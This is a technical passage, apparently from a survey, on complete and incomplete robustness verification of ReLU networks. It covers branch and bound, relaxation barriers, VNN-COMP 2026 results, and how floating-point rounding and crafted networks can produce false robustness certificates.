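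If $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints describe the triangle that linear programming uses. The optimiser starts from this relaxation and branches on a variable with a fractional value. In the small network at ε = 0.7, the relaxed solution has $a = 0.643$ for $h_2$, while the value of $a$ for $h_1$ can be a whole number. The optimiser therefore branches on $h_2$, which is the useful choice.

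Narrow ranges between $l$ and $u$ make the problem faster to solve because they give small triangles. Three earlier encodings used the symmetric range from $-M$ to $M$, where $M$ is the larger of $-l$ and $u$. For the small network at ε = 0.7, this would lower the initial bound from −0.043 to −0.4. Tjeng and colleagues keep $l$ and $u$ separate and compute them in stages, using interval arithmetic first and solving a linear program only for units whose sign is still uncertain. Stable units need no variable $a$, and the encoding drops any wrong class that can never have the highest score within the ball.

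These steps leave very little branching in favourable cases. For one convolutional MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, the verifier took an average of 3.52 seconds per image, including 0.08 seconds for the final optimisation. It explored 1.9 branching nodes on average, with a median of zero. When Tjeng and colleagues computed $l$ and $u$ for all valid images instead of the norm ball, the final optimisation took an average of 56 seconds and explored 650 nodes. This network was trained with a method designed to make proofs easier, so the figures do not carry over to ordinary networks.

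The verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding minimum distances, and it handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues used it to obtain the 4.38% mentioned earlier, the first exact figure for the share of MNIST test images on which a classifier can be fooled at ε = 0.1.

### Split constraints in bound propagation

Solving a linear program for every case is slow. Linear bound propagation is much faster, but its final step minimises a linear function over the whole box of allowed inputs and so ignores the constraint that defines the case.

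The small network at ε = 0.7 shows how much this can cost. Suppose the verifier has split on $h_1$ and is considering the part where $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, so that $h_1 = 0$. With the upper line for $h_2$, the margin is at least

$$1.157 - 0.857\,x_1 + 0.857\,x_2.$$

Over the whole box, this has a minimum of −0.9 at (1.7, −0.7). But $x_1 + x_2$ equals 1 at that input, so the input does not belong to this case.

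β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrects this with a Lagrange multiplier. It adds $\beta(x_1 + x_2)$ to the expression for some β ≥ 0. Within the case this term is zero or negative, so the expression is still a valid lower bound there. Outside the case the term is positive and raises the bound at inputs that should not count. With β = 0.857, the $x_1$ terms cancel and leave $1.157 + 1.714\,x_2$, whose minimum over the box is −0.043. That is the bound a linear program would give for this case.

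If the split requires a positive input, the verifier subtracts the term. In a deep network, the verifier changes the coefficient of $z$ by β when the backward substitution reaches the split unit, then continues as before. Any non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient ascent and stop at any time. As with α-CROWN, the calculation suits a GPU, which can process many cases at once.

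The tool α,β-CROWN combines this method with several others, including cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that exclude relaxed solutions without excluding any real input. For smaller networks, it also uses the mixed-integer encoding with $l$ and $u$ from α-CROWN. In 2025 its developers added the Clip-and-Verify framework, which discards parts of a case that the tool has already proved safe and tightens the ranges in the hidden layers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, repeat the developers' claim that the framework reduced problem size and running time by more than half on networks that prove the stability of a controller.

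### Satisfiability solvers

Reluplex, published by Katz and colleagues in 2017, treats verification as a satisfiability problem. The solver looks for variable values that satisfy the network's equations, keep the input in the norm ball and give a margin of zero or less. If none exist, the network is robust within that ball.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It treats the input $z$ and output $h$ of each unit as separate variables and first finds values that satisfy only the linear constraints. It then looks for units where $h$ differs from ReLU($z$), changes one value to match the other, and restores any linear constraint that this breaks. The solver splits on the sign of a unit's input only if the unit needs repair too often. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also postpones splits this way.

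In the small network at ε = 0.7, the solver might start at (0.7, −0.7) with $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1.5$. The margin is then 0, as a counterexample requires, but the input of $h_2$ is only 1.4. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 brings that input up to 1.5, but it also raises the input of $h_1$ to 0.1. $h_1$ must then rise to 0.1, and $h_2$ must rise to 1.6 to keep the margin at 0. However much $x_1$ increases, $h_2$ stays 0.1 above its input. After a few such repairs, the solver splits on the sign of $h_2$, and the simplex method finds that neither case has a solution.

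NeuralSAT, a more recent tool, adds conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When a set of signs leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the signs that caused it and excludes that combination from the rest of the search. In the small network, it could rule out $h_1$ and $h_2$ both being inactive. In a large network, one such exclusion can eliminate many cases.

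### Why the worst case is hard

In the paper that introduced Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution to any instance whose answer is yes. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. No known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

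The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The hidden unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\big)$$

is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. An output that starts at 1 and subtracts one such unit per clause therefore reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

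The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the formula. Two further units per variable detect these values by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A second output sums this expression over all the variables. The formula has a solution exactly when some input with every coordinate from 0 to 1 makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that answered every such question quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

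The problem is also in NP, because given the sign of every unit at a counterexample, a single linear program can find a suitable input. However, there is no known certificate of robustness that is always short and easy to check.

If P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, NP-completeness means that no complete verifier is fast on every network and input, but it does not determine how long a particular image will take. Bosman and colleagues note that commercial optimisers solve many mixed-integer instances in reasonable time, although the problem is NP-hard in general. Small random formulas can also be manageable. Edoardo Manino used a similar translation to build a competition benchmark from 100 of them, each with 2 to 100 variables, and four tools in the 2026 competition answered all 100 questions correctly.

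The difficulty depends heavily on how many units are unstable, and that number can vary between networks that compute the same function. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z - c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - z) + c$ always equals $z$, so two unstable units can replace one that is always active without changing the output. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's benchmark ReluSplitter uses this kind of change to make existing verification problems harder, including some on fully-connected MNIST networks. α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 instances in 2026, but SuperSimple, which cannot split problems into cases, solved only 52.

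### From yes-or-no answers to a radius

Most complete verifiers check one value of ε at a time. The binary search that finds a certified radius with CROWN also works with these verifiers, and each check halves the range that contains the critical radius.

For the small network, the search can start between 0.683, which α-CROWN has proved, and 1, where a misclassification is known. The midpoint 0.842 gives a counterexample, and so does 0.762. The next two midpoints, 0.723 and 0.742, give proofs. These four queries narrow the critical radius to between 0.742 and 0.762.

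The search becomes less efficient when a query times out, because a time-out in the middle of the range does not show which half contains the critical radius, and it may take an hour. Bosman and colleagues reduce this problem by running $k$ queries in parallel, at values of ε that divide the remaining range into $k + 1$ equal parts. When the verifier finds a proof at one ε, they stop the queries at smaller values, and when it finds a counterexample, they stop the queries at larger values. When a query finishes without settling one that is still running, they start another in the middle of the updated range. If time-outs remain between the largest proved ε and the smallest ε with a counterexample, they report the proved value as a lower bound.

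The idea comes from Cicalese and colleagues, who had worked out optimal strategies for searches in which answers are delayed and at most one answer is missing. Bosman and colleagues tested it on 1,147 pairs, each made up of one of 12 fully-connected MNIST networks and a training image that the network classified correctly. The search covered 200 values of ε and used one processor core, with a limit of one hour per query. The averages per pair were as follows:

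| Parallel queries | Average queries | Most queries | Processor time (s) | Elapsed time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 74 | 10,162 | 9,781 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 19 | 12,750 | 6,717 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 31 | 19,582 | 5,574 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 54 | 27,234 | 4,433 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 54 | 15,657 | 5,878 |

Ordinary binary search over 200 values needs at most 8 queries if every query gets an answer. In this experiment it needed 12.7 on average and 74 in the worst case, because 9% of the 107,495 queries across the whole experiment ran out of time or memory. Running two queries in parallel reduced the worst case to 19 and the elapsed time by almost a third. Running eight cut the elapsed time by more than half but used 2.7 times as much processor time. Running sixteen was slower than running eight, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to each query having less memory. All five settings produced the same radii.

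Even the fastest setting took 74 minutes per image on average, on networks that are small by current standards. An optimiser that minimises the distance directly avoids the repeated queries of binary search. Besides the mixed-integer formulation, Bosman and colleagues mention MarabouOpt, which Strong and colleagues adapted from Marabou for this purpose. Bosman and colleagues chose binary search because it works with any verifier.

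### Scale and speed in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 is the most recent broad comparison of verifiers. Thirteen tools took part, up from seven ranked in 2025, and each team chose one of three types of cloud computer with similar prices. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers capped the total time for most benchmarks at six hours and gave no credit for speed within the limit. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 instances counted as much as one with 1,080.

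α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points and solved 94% of the instances. Vibecheck followed with 2,279. Its team at Stony Brook University had produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT scored 1,814 and NeuralSAT 1,726, well ahead of NNV with 1,150. NeuralSAT would have finished third without its 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, 86 of them on a single benchmark.

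Six of the benchmarks contain fully-connected networks without any other kind of layer. The last two columns show how many instances each tool solved.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Weights and biases | Instances | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 823 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 92 |
| CORA (images) | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 180 | 152 | 147 |
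| SAT ReLU (logical formulas) | 2–100 | 100–35,000 | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| Dist Shift (distorted digits) | 792 | 342,000–855,000 | 72 | 72 | 61 |
| TLL Verify Bench (synthetic) | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 32 | 32 | 0 |

Overall, α,β-CROWN solved 98% of these instances and SuperSimple solved 72%. But SafeNLP accounts for almost two thirds of the total, and its networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units. Without SafeNLP, the shares fall to 95% and 64%. All 28 instances that α,β-CROWN did not solve come from CORA, whose networks have seven hidden layers of 250 units. The time limit for CORA averages only 30 seconds per instance, so some of the 28 may be solvable with more time.

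ACAS Xu shows how much faster complete verification has become. Its 45 networks produce collision-avoidance advice for aircraft, and each has 300 hidden units in six layers. The original experiments by Katz and colleagues took from seconds to days per property, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of about two minutes, and α,β-CROWN took less than three seconds on most of them.

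SuperSimple solved 46% of the main-track instances. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. A simple attack is therefore enough for most instances with known counterexamples, and branch and bound mainly adds proofs. The 27% figure understates what plain bound propagation can do, because the teams behind several benchmarks had removed instances that CROWN could prove on its own. On CORA, which was not filtered this way, SuperSimple produced 21 proofs and α,β-CROWN produced 25.

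A tool can earn points for a robust instance without having a proof. SobolBox samples inputs, improves the most promising ones with an optimiser, and may report a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound. On TLL Verify Bench, all 20 such answers were correct, and SobolBox earned full marks. The organisers would eventually like to require a proof that others can check.

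A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some allowed only a single pixel to change. It did worse on six much smaller convolutional networks that Konstantin Kaulen had trained for certified robustness. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 5% of these runs overall and on 14% for one network. He then selected 60 images for the competition, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, more than any other tool.

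## Why certified bounds fall short of the true distance

The same certified radius can result from a fragile network or a crude verifier. For the small network at (1, 0), intervals certify a radius of 0.375, but the critical radius is 0.75. A second network, with scores $A = 1.5$ and $B = \mathrm{ReLU}(4x_2)$, has the same margin of 1.5 at (1, 0) and the same interval bound, 1.5 − 4ε, so intervals certify the same radius. This network misclassifies every input with $x_2$ above 0.375, so its critical radius is also 0.375.

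An attack on the comparison network might find the misclassified input (1, 0.4), which shows that no verifier could certify much more than 0.375. If the closest misclassified input an attack finds on the small network is (1, −0.8), the critical radius could be anywhere from 0.375 to 0.8. A tighter incomplete verifier can raise the lower bound to 0.683, but the radius could still be anywhere from there to 0.8. Only a complete verifier that finishes its search establishes that the critical radius is 0.75.

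### Enclosing units one at a time

The relaxation gap is the difference between the critical radius and the largest radius that a relaxation can certify. For the small network with optimised slopes, it is 0.75 − 0.683 = 0.067. The triangle is the smallest convex region around the graph of one ReLU, and the bounds $l$ and $u$ are exact in this network, so any method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex region certifies at most 0.683.

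A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. This requirement lets in impossible values. At ε = 0.683, the relaxed minimum has $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1.5$, a pair that no input in the ball produces. The value 1.5 comes from the line between two actual inputs, (0.317, 0.683) and (1.683, −0.683), where $h_2$ is 0 and 2.366. At both, $h_1$ equals 1, so mixing them would also give $h_1 = 1$. The relaxed solution can instead combine $h_2 = 1.5$ with $h_1 = 0$ because each value is within its own triangle and neither triangle restricts the combination.

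A constraint on both units together excludes this solution. The input of $h_2$ exceeds the input of $h_1$ by $-2x_2$, which is at most 2ε. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so

$$h_2 - h_1 \le 2\varepsilon.$$

The margin $1.5 + h_1 - h_2$ is then at least 1.5 − 2ε, and the certified radius rises to 0.75. At ε = 0.683, the constraint limits $h_2 - h_1$ to at most 1.366, which rules out the difference of 1.5.

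The joint constraint works because it uses the link between the two inputs. With only the separate ranges, each from 1 − 2ε to 1 + 2ε, the verifier would have to allow every pair of values in them. The smallest convex region around both ReLUs would then be the two triangles combined, and the radius would stay at 0.683.

For a network with one hidden layer, the smallest convex region containing all joint values of the inputs and hidden units gives the exact minimum margin against each wrong class. The margin is a linear function of the hidden units, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex region containing it. This argument no longer applies if a second layer of ReLUs follows.

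### The convex relaxation barrier

Methods that enclose each ReLU separately share a limit on how tight their bounds can be. Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier and measured its effect on larger networks. Their framework covers interval propagation, Fast-Lin, zonotopes, CROWN and DeepPoly, as well as verifiers that solve the dual problem, in which every choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound. They proved that the best dual bound equals the best bound from the original relaxation, so switching to the dual can save time but cannot give a tighter bound. The framework excludes exact solvers, semidefinite relaxations, Lipschitz bounds and relaxations that enclose a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it.

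To find the limit, Salman and colleagues computed the tightest relaxation in the framework. Working layer by layer, they solved two linear programs for every hidden unit, one for $l$ and one for $u$, and then one for each wrong class. They estimated that ten images on a network with 10,000 units would require about 100,000 linear programs and 11 days on one machine. They ran the whole study on 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time.

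One of their networks was a fully-connected MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained in the standard way. They compared the best relaxation with a fast method by Wong and Kolter and with the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which had a time limit of one hour. The table gives percentages of the test images. The known errors are images for which the network misclassifies some point in the norm ball, including the 2.05% that it gets wrong without any perturbation.

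| ε | Known errors | No proof from the complete verifier | No proof from the best relaxation | No proof from the fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.16 | 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| 0.03 | 20.43 | 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| 0.05 | 53.37 | 94.04 | 97.95 | 99.39 |

At ε = 0.02, the complete verifier proved robustness for 86.5% of the images and the best relaxation for 73.6%. At least 12.9% of the images are therefore robust but cannot be proved robust by any method in the framework. The years of computation reduced the share of images without a proof by less than nine percentage points compared with the fast method.

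Salman and colleagues also compared radii, but only for ten images per network. Across their MNIST networks with standard or adversarial training, the attack distance was typically 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. For the network in the table, the fast method certified an average radius of 0.0142 and the best relaxation 0.0158, while the attack succeeded at 0.0281. The attack may have missed closer misclassified inputs, so these figures may somewhat overstate the relaxation gap. The comparison with the complete verifier avoids this problem. Networks trained to suit a relaxation have much smaller gaps.

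### Enclosing several units together

Branch and bound overcomes the barrier by relaxing each case separately. Multi-neuron relaxations instead enclose several units of a layer in one convex region. Singh and colleagues introduced the first, k-ReLU, in 2019. It considers up to $k$ unstable units at a time, because a joint region for a whole layer would take too much computation. In 2022, Müller and colleagues introduced PRIMA, which approximates the joint regions to handle larger networks, and Ferrari and colleagues used multi-neuron relaxations inside branch and bound. Cutting planes, such as the constraint $h_2 - h_1 \le 2\varepsilon$, serve a similar purpose in α,β-CROWN.

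Grouping the unstable units does not always help. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give the example of a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The example network has only one unstable unit, so k-ReLU gives the same result as the triangle relaxation for every $k$. The upper line of the triangle is $h \le (x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ it allows $h = 0.5$, so the output can reach 1.5, although its true maximum is 1. A joint region that also includes $x_2$ gives the constraint $h \le 1 - x_2$, because $x_1$ cannot exceed 1. This limits the output, $h + x_2$, to 1, which is exact.

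### Limits on rewriting the network

Two networks can compute the same function even though one is much harder to verify than the other. An alternative to improving the relaxation is therefore to look for an equivalent network on which it gives tighter bounds. Several theorems limit what this approach can achieve.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line where a network's output should be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so each point could have a robustness radius of up to 1. They prove that there is no feed-forward ReLU network for which interval arithmetic can certify every radius below 1 at all three points.

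A network that is robust at all these radii does exist. One example is

$$1 - |x| = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

which is positive exactly between −1 and 1. Around 0, intervals place both ReLUs between 0 and ε, although only one can be positive at a time. They bound the output below by 1 − 2ε and certify only half the true radius.

The theorem covers every other network too. To meet the requirement, a network's output would have to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that when a ReLU network gives the same output at several inputs, interval propagation computes an output range containing that value for some box strictly inside the range these inputs span. Here, the box is an interval from $a$ to $b$, with $-1 < a \le b < 1$, and the value is 0. The interval proof around 0 therefore fails at some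 radius below 1.

A stronger limit holds for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose points at 2, 4, 6 and so on have alternating classes, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For any $0 < \alpha \le 1$, if there are at least $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ points, there is no such network for which interval analysis certifies a radius of α at every point. At a radius of 0.5, half the maximum possible, nine points are too many. Yet a network with one hidden layer can be robust at every radius below 1, however many points there are.

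Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, extended the question to tighter relaxations. They call a relaxation precise for a network if it gives the exact lowest and highest output for every input box. Their theorems concern continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute. For functions of one input, the results are as follows:

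- Intervals are precise for some network computing any given monotone function, but for no network that computes $|x|$.
- Linear bounds and the triangle are precise for some network computing any given monotone or convex function. Whether this extends to all piecewise linear functions was still open.
- A joint region for all units of a layer is precise for some network computing any given piecewise linear function, and one hidden layer is enough.

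Baader and colleagues prove that with two inputs, the triangle is imprecise even for the maximum, whichever finite ReLU network computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$. Their proof takes an arbitrary network for the maximum and a square around a point where $x_1 = x_2$, small enough that any ReLU that switches inside it does so along the line $x_1 = x_2$. On such a square, a linear function plus a multiple of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ can replace the whole network without loosening the triangle's bounds. To equal the maximum, this replacement must be $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, for which the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the unit square, where the true maximum is 1. The original network must be at least as imprecise. The maximum is still easy to bound without a relaxation because it never decreases when an input rises, so its values at two corners of the box give the exact range.

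### Limits of joint relaxations

Joint relaxations are also limited. Mao and colleagues study the strongest relaxation that handles one layer at a time, which uses the smallest convex region containing all possible combinations of a layer's inputs and outputs. They prove that for any input region and any number $T$, there is a ReLU network for which this relaxation's lower bound is at least $T$ below the true minimum.

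Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first hidden layer with the units

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5).$$

The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, which is at least 1 for every input in the region. The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce the hidden values (2, 0) and (0, 2). A convex set that contains both must also contain their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0. No input produces (1, 1), but the next layer's relaxation must include it. Multiplying the output weights by $T$ raises the error to at least $T$.

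Enclosing several consecutive layers together would remove the error in this example, but Mao and colleagues show that the limit returns in deeper networks. They separate the two parts of the network with layers that copy their inputs unchanged, adding enough that no group of layers relaxed together spans both parts. This works even if each group can contain any fixed share of the layers short of all of them. A relaxation that encloses all the layers at once is exact, but computing it amounts to solving the original problem. A verifier that relies on convex relaxation alone, without splitting, therefore cannot be complete.

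Mao and colleagues also prove that, for any network and any single input region, there is an equivalent network for which the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. Their construction adds layers that clip the output at its true minimum and maximum, so it requires knowing those values in advance and, as they acknowledge, is not practical. They present this as something that methods enclosing one ReLU at a time cannot achieve, but the result of Baader and colleagues for those methods requires one network to be precise on every box, whereas the clipped network only has to be precise on one. For example, on the unit square, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \max(x_1, x_2))$ equals the maximum, and even plain intervals bound it exactly between 0 and 1. The maximum still separates the two kinds of relaxation under the stricter standard, since the joint region that includes $x_2$ is exact on every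 box.

They also compare the number of cases that branch and bound needs with each relaxation. If branching continues until the bounds are exact, the strongest joint relaxation never needs more cases in the worst case than a relaxation of single units, and it can need exponentially fewer. But a verifier checking robustness can stop as soon as a bound is positive, and each joint relaxation takes longer to solve, so the result does not settle which approach is faster in practice.

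### Why some network is always easy to certify

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2020) proved an earlier theorem that these limits may seem to contradict. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance δ above 0, some finite ReLU network approximates the function and has interval propagation bounds that, on every box in the region, are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum.

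The approximation theorem is consistent with the three-point theorem because it allows a tolerance δ. Applied to $1 - |x|$, it gives a network whose interval lower bound around 0 is at least 1 − ε − δ. With δ = 0.01, intervals certify every radius below 0.99, and networks built for smaller δ can be certified at radii closer to 1. Mirman and colleagues prove only that intervals cannot certify every radius below 1 for a single network. Similarly, some network approximates the maximum closely enough for intervals to bound it by 1 + δ on the unit square, although no network gives exact interval bounds for even the triangle on every box.

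The stronger limit for one hidden layer does not conflict with the approximation theorem either, because the approximating networks can have more layers. Mirman and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues with showing that two hidden layers are enough. Mao and colleagues prove that every relaxation has some network that it bounds badly. This is compatible with the approximation theorem, which only requires that each function can be approximated by some network that intervals bound well.

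Mirman and colleagues suggest that their results explain why networks trained for interval proofs are so much less accurate than ordinary networks. The three-point theorem cannot explain a large difference by itself, since it does not rule out proofs for 99% of the radius. But the approximation theorem does not guarantee that a suitable network will be small or that training will find one. Mirman and colleagues also cite a result by Wang and colleagues that converting an arbitrary network into a form that intervals can analyse well is NP-hard.

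### Depth, unstable units and time-outs

For a given network, the looseness of a relaxation starts with the unstable units. The upper line for a unit is furthest from the ReLU at $z = 0$, where it is too high by

$$\frac{u\,|l|}{u + |l|}.$$

In the small network, this error is zero until ε reaches 0.5, when the units become unstable. It is 0.18 at ε = 0.6 and 0.42 at ε = 0.75. Each unstable unit can lower the bound on the margin by up to its own error times the size of its coefficient, so small errors in many units can add up to a large one.

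Errors compound with depth because any looseness in the early layers widens the ranges between $l$ and $u$ in the later ones. Doubling both $l$ and $u$ doubles the error of an unstable unit, and a wider range can also make a stable unit unstable. In the experiments by Salman and colleagues, the best relaxation fell short of the attack distance by a median of 46% for the network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The median shortfall was 57% with nine such layers and 63% with nine layers of 500 units. These networks all had standard training, but each was tested on only ten images, so the results give only a rough idea of the effect of depth.

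A complete verifier removes these errors only if it has enough time. If time runs out while the lower bound for any open case is still negative, it has to return "unknown", as an incomplete verifier would. In the table above, the complete verifier left 3.3% of the images undecided at ε = 0.02, 28.2% at 0.03 and 40.7% at 0.05. Larger norm balls make more units unstable, and each additional unstable unit can double the number of cases. At ε = 0.05, the complete verifier proved robustness for only 6% of the images, compared with 2% for the best relaxation.

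The certified radius from a complete verifier can therefore depend on the time limit, the hardware and the rule for choosing splits. In the small network, a verifier with time for only one split certifies a radius of 0.75 if it splits on $h_2$, but 0.683 if it splits on $h_1$.

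## Whether the proof holds for the network that runs

A complete verifier with enough time proves that the small network is robust at (1, 0) for every ε below 0.75. Like most verifiers, it treats weights, inputs and scores as real numbers with unlimited precision. The computer that runs the network stores each value with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of each operation. The proof therefore applies to a slightly different network from the one in use.

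### Rounding and the order of operations

Many networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. In this format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 ($2^{24}$) gives 16,777,216 again, because 16,777,217 needs 25 binary digits and the computer rounds it down. As a result, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1, although the two expressions are equal in ordinary algebra.

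A unit in a fully-connected network may add hundreds of products, and software libraries add them in different orders on different processors. A graphics processor typically splits a long sum into parts and computes them in parallel. Two computers can therefore get slightly different scores from the same weights and image.

In the small network, rounding can eliminate a margin that was correctly proved positive for real numbers. The input (1, −0.74999994) is less than 0.75 away from (1, 0), so the proof guarantees that class A has the higher score there. The exact scores are about 1.75000006 for A and 1.74999994 for B. Between 1 and 2, consecutive 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000012 apart, and each score falls halfway between 1.75 and a neighbouring number. The standard rule for halfway cases rounds both scores to 1.75, so the running network's margin is 0.

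Rounding affects only inputs within about 0.0000001 of the true boundary, but the effect grows as precision falls. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format that some AI hardware uses for speed, spaces the numbers between 1 and 2 about 0.0078 apart, 65,536 times the spacing in the standard 32-bit format.

### Misclassifications inside the certified region

Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for such failures in networks that nobody had designed to fail, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They used adversarial training to train small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and checked them with the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. For each dataset, they took 32 test images that the verifier had proved robust and darkened each one until the proof only just succeeded. They then searched the norm ball near the point with the smallest margin, changing pixels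 by tiny random amounts.

They repeated the search for five ways of computing the convolutional layers in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified input inside a ball that the verifier had certified as containing none. CIFAR-10 accounted for 66 of these cases and MNIST for 16. The Winograd method, which computes convolutions quickly but with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32, more than any other method.

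It was much harder to get a false certificate from CROWN on the same MNIST network. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original images but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are loose, so they are positive only when the true margin is well above zero. This gives it a safety buffer that a complete verifier lacks, but the buffer protects only against accidental errors. Jia and Rinard designed a network to defeat it, and CROWN certified that network as robust even though all five implementations misclassified inputs inside the ball.

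An adversary who supplies the network can cause far larger errors. Tjeng and colleagues had studied an MNIST classifier and found misclassified inputs within ε = 0.1 of 4.38% of the test images. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) modified this classifier to give a wrong answer whenever a certain small pattern appeared. Inputs with that pattern lay within ε of every test image, so the correct figure was 100%, but the verifier still reported 4.38%. The network and the verifier both used 64-bit numbers, so matching their precision did not prevent the error.

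In that experiment, the rounding error occurred in the optimiser inside the verifier. Even a verifier that made no rounding errors could prove something false about the network as it runs. It could correctly prove that 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 1 in real arithmetic, but a computer that adds from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gets 0. An adversary who knows how the network will run can exploit this difference against any verifier that uses only real arithmetic.

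### How likely accidental failures are

Without an adversary, rounding matters only if the smallest margin in the ball is about as small as the rounding error. In Jia and Rinard's experiment, random changes succeeded in all 35 cases where the search started from a margin below 0.00000083, and the largest starting margin they overcame was 0.00032. If the smallest margins of 10,000 test images were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about three would be below 0.00032 and probably none below 0.00000083. Real margins are not spread so evenly, but the estimate suggests that rounding rarely changes certified accuracy noticeably.

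Zombori and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They changed every weight of the unmodified MNIST classifier at random by up to one part in a million, and the verifier gave the same answer as before for every test image. With changes of up to one part in a thousand, the share of images with a misclassification in the ball fell from 4.38% to 4.37%. These changes were large compared with the relative rounding error of a single 32-bit operation, which is at most about 0.06 parts in a million. But they tested only one network, which its designers had trained for certified robustness.

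Verifiers do make accidental errors. Jia and Rinard cite earlier reports that Reluplex and the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues occasionally gave wrong results on large benchmarks. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier had also returned "not a number", the floating-point code for an undefined result, on networks with some of their weights removed.

An attacker who can choose the starting image, as in the darkening experiment, can pick a borderline case, where the proof barely succeeds. The search for a critical radius also ends at a borderline case, so the last digits of the radius depend on rounding even in a well-behaved network. This makes no practical difference at the 0.002 resolution Bosman and colleagues used, but anyone who claims a radius is exact to eight decimal places needs to specify the arithmetic used.

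### Errors in verifier software

A programming mistake in a verifier can cause much larger errors than rounding does, and is hard to notice. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample, the first tool may be better than the others or it may be wrong. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case from the 2023 competition. Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network, and no participant could find a counterexample. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

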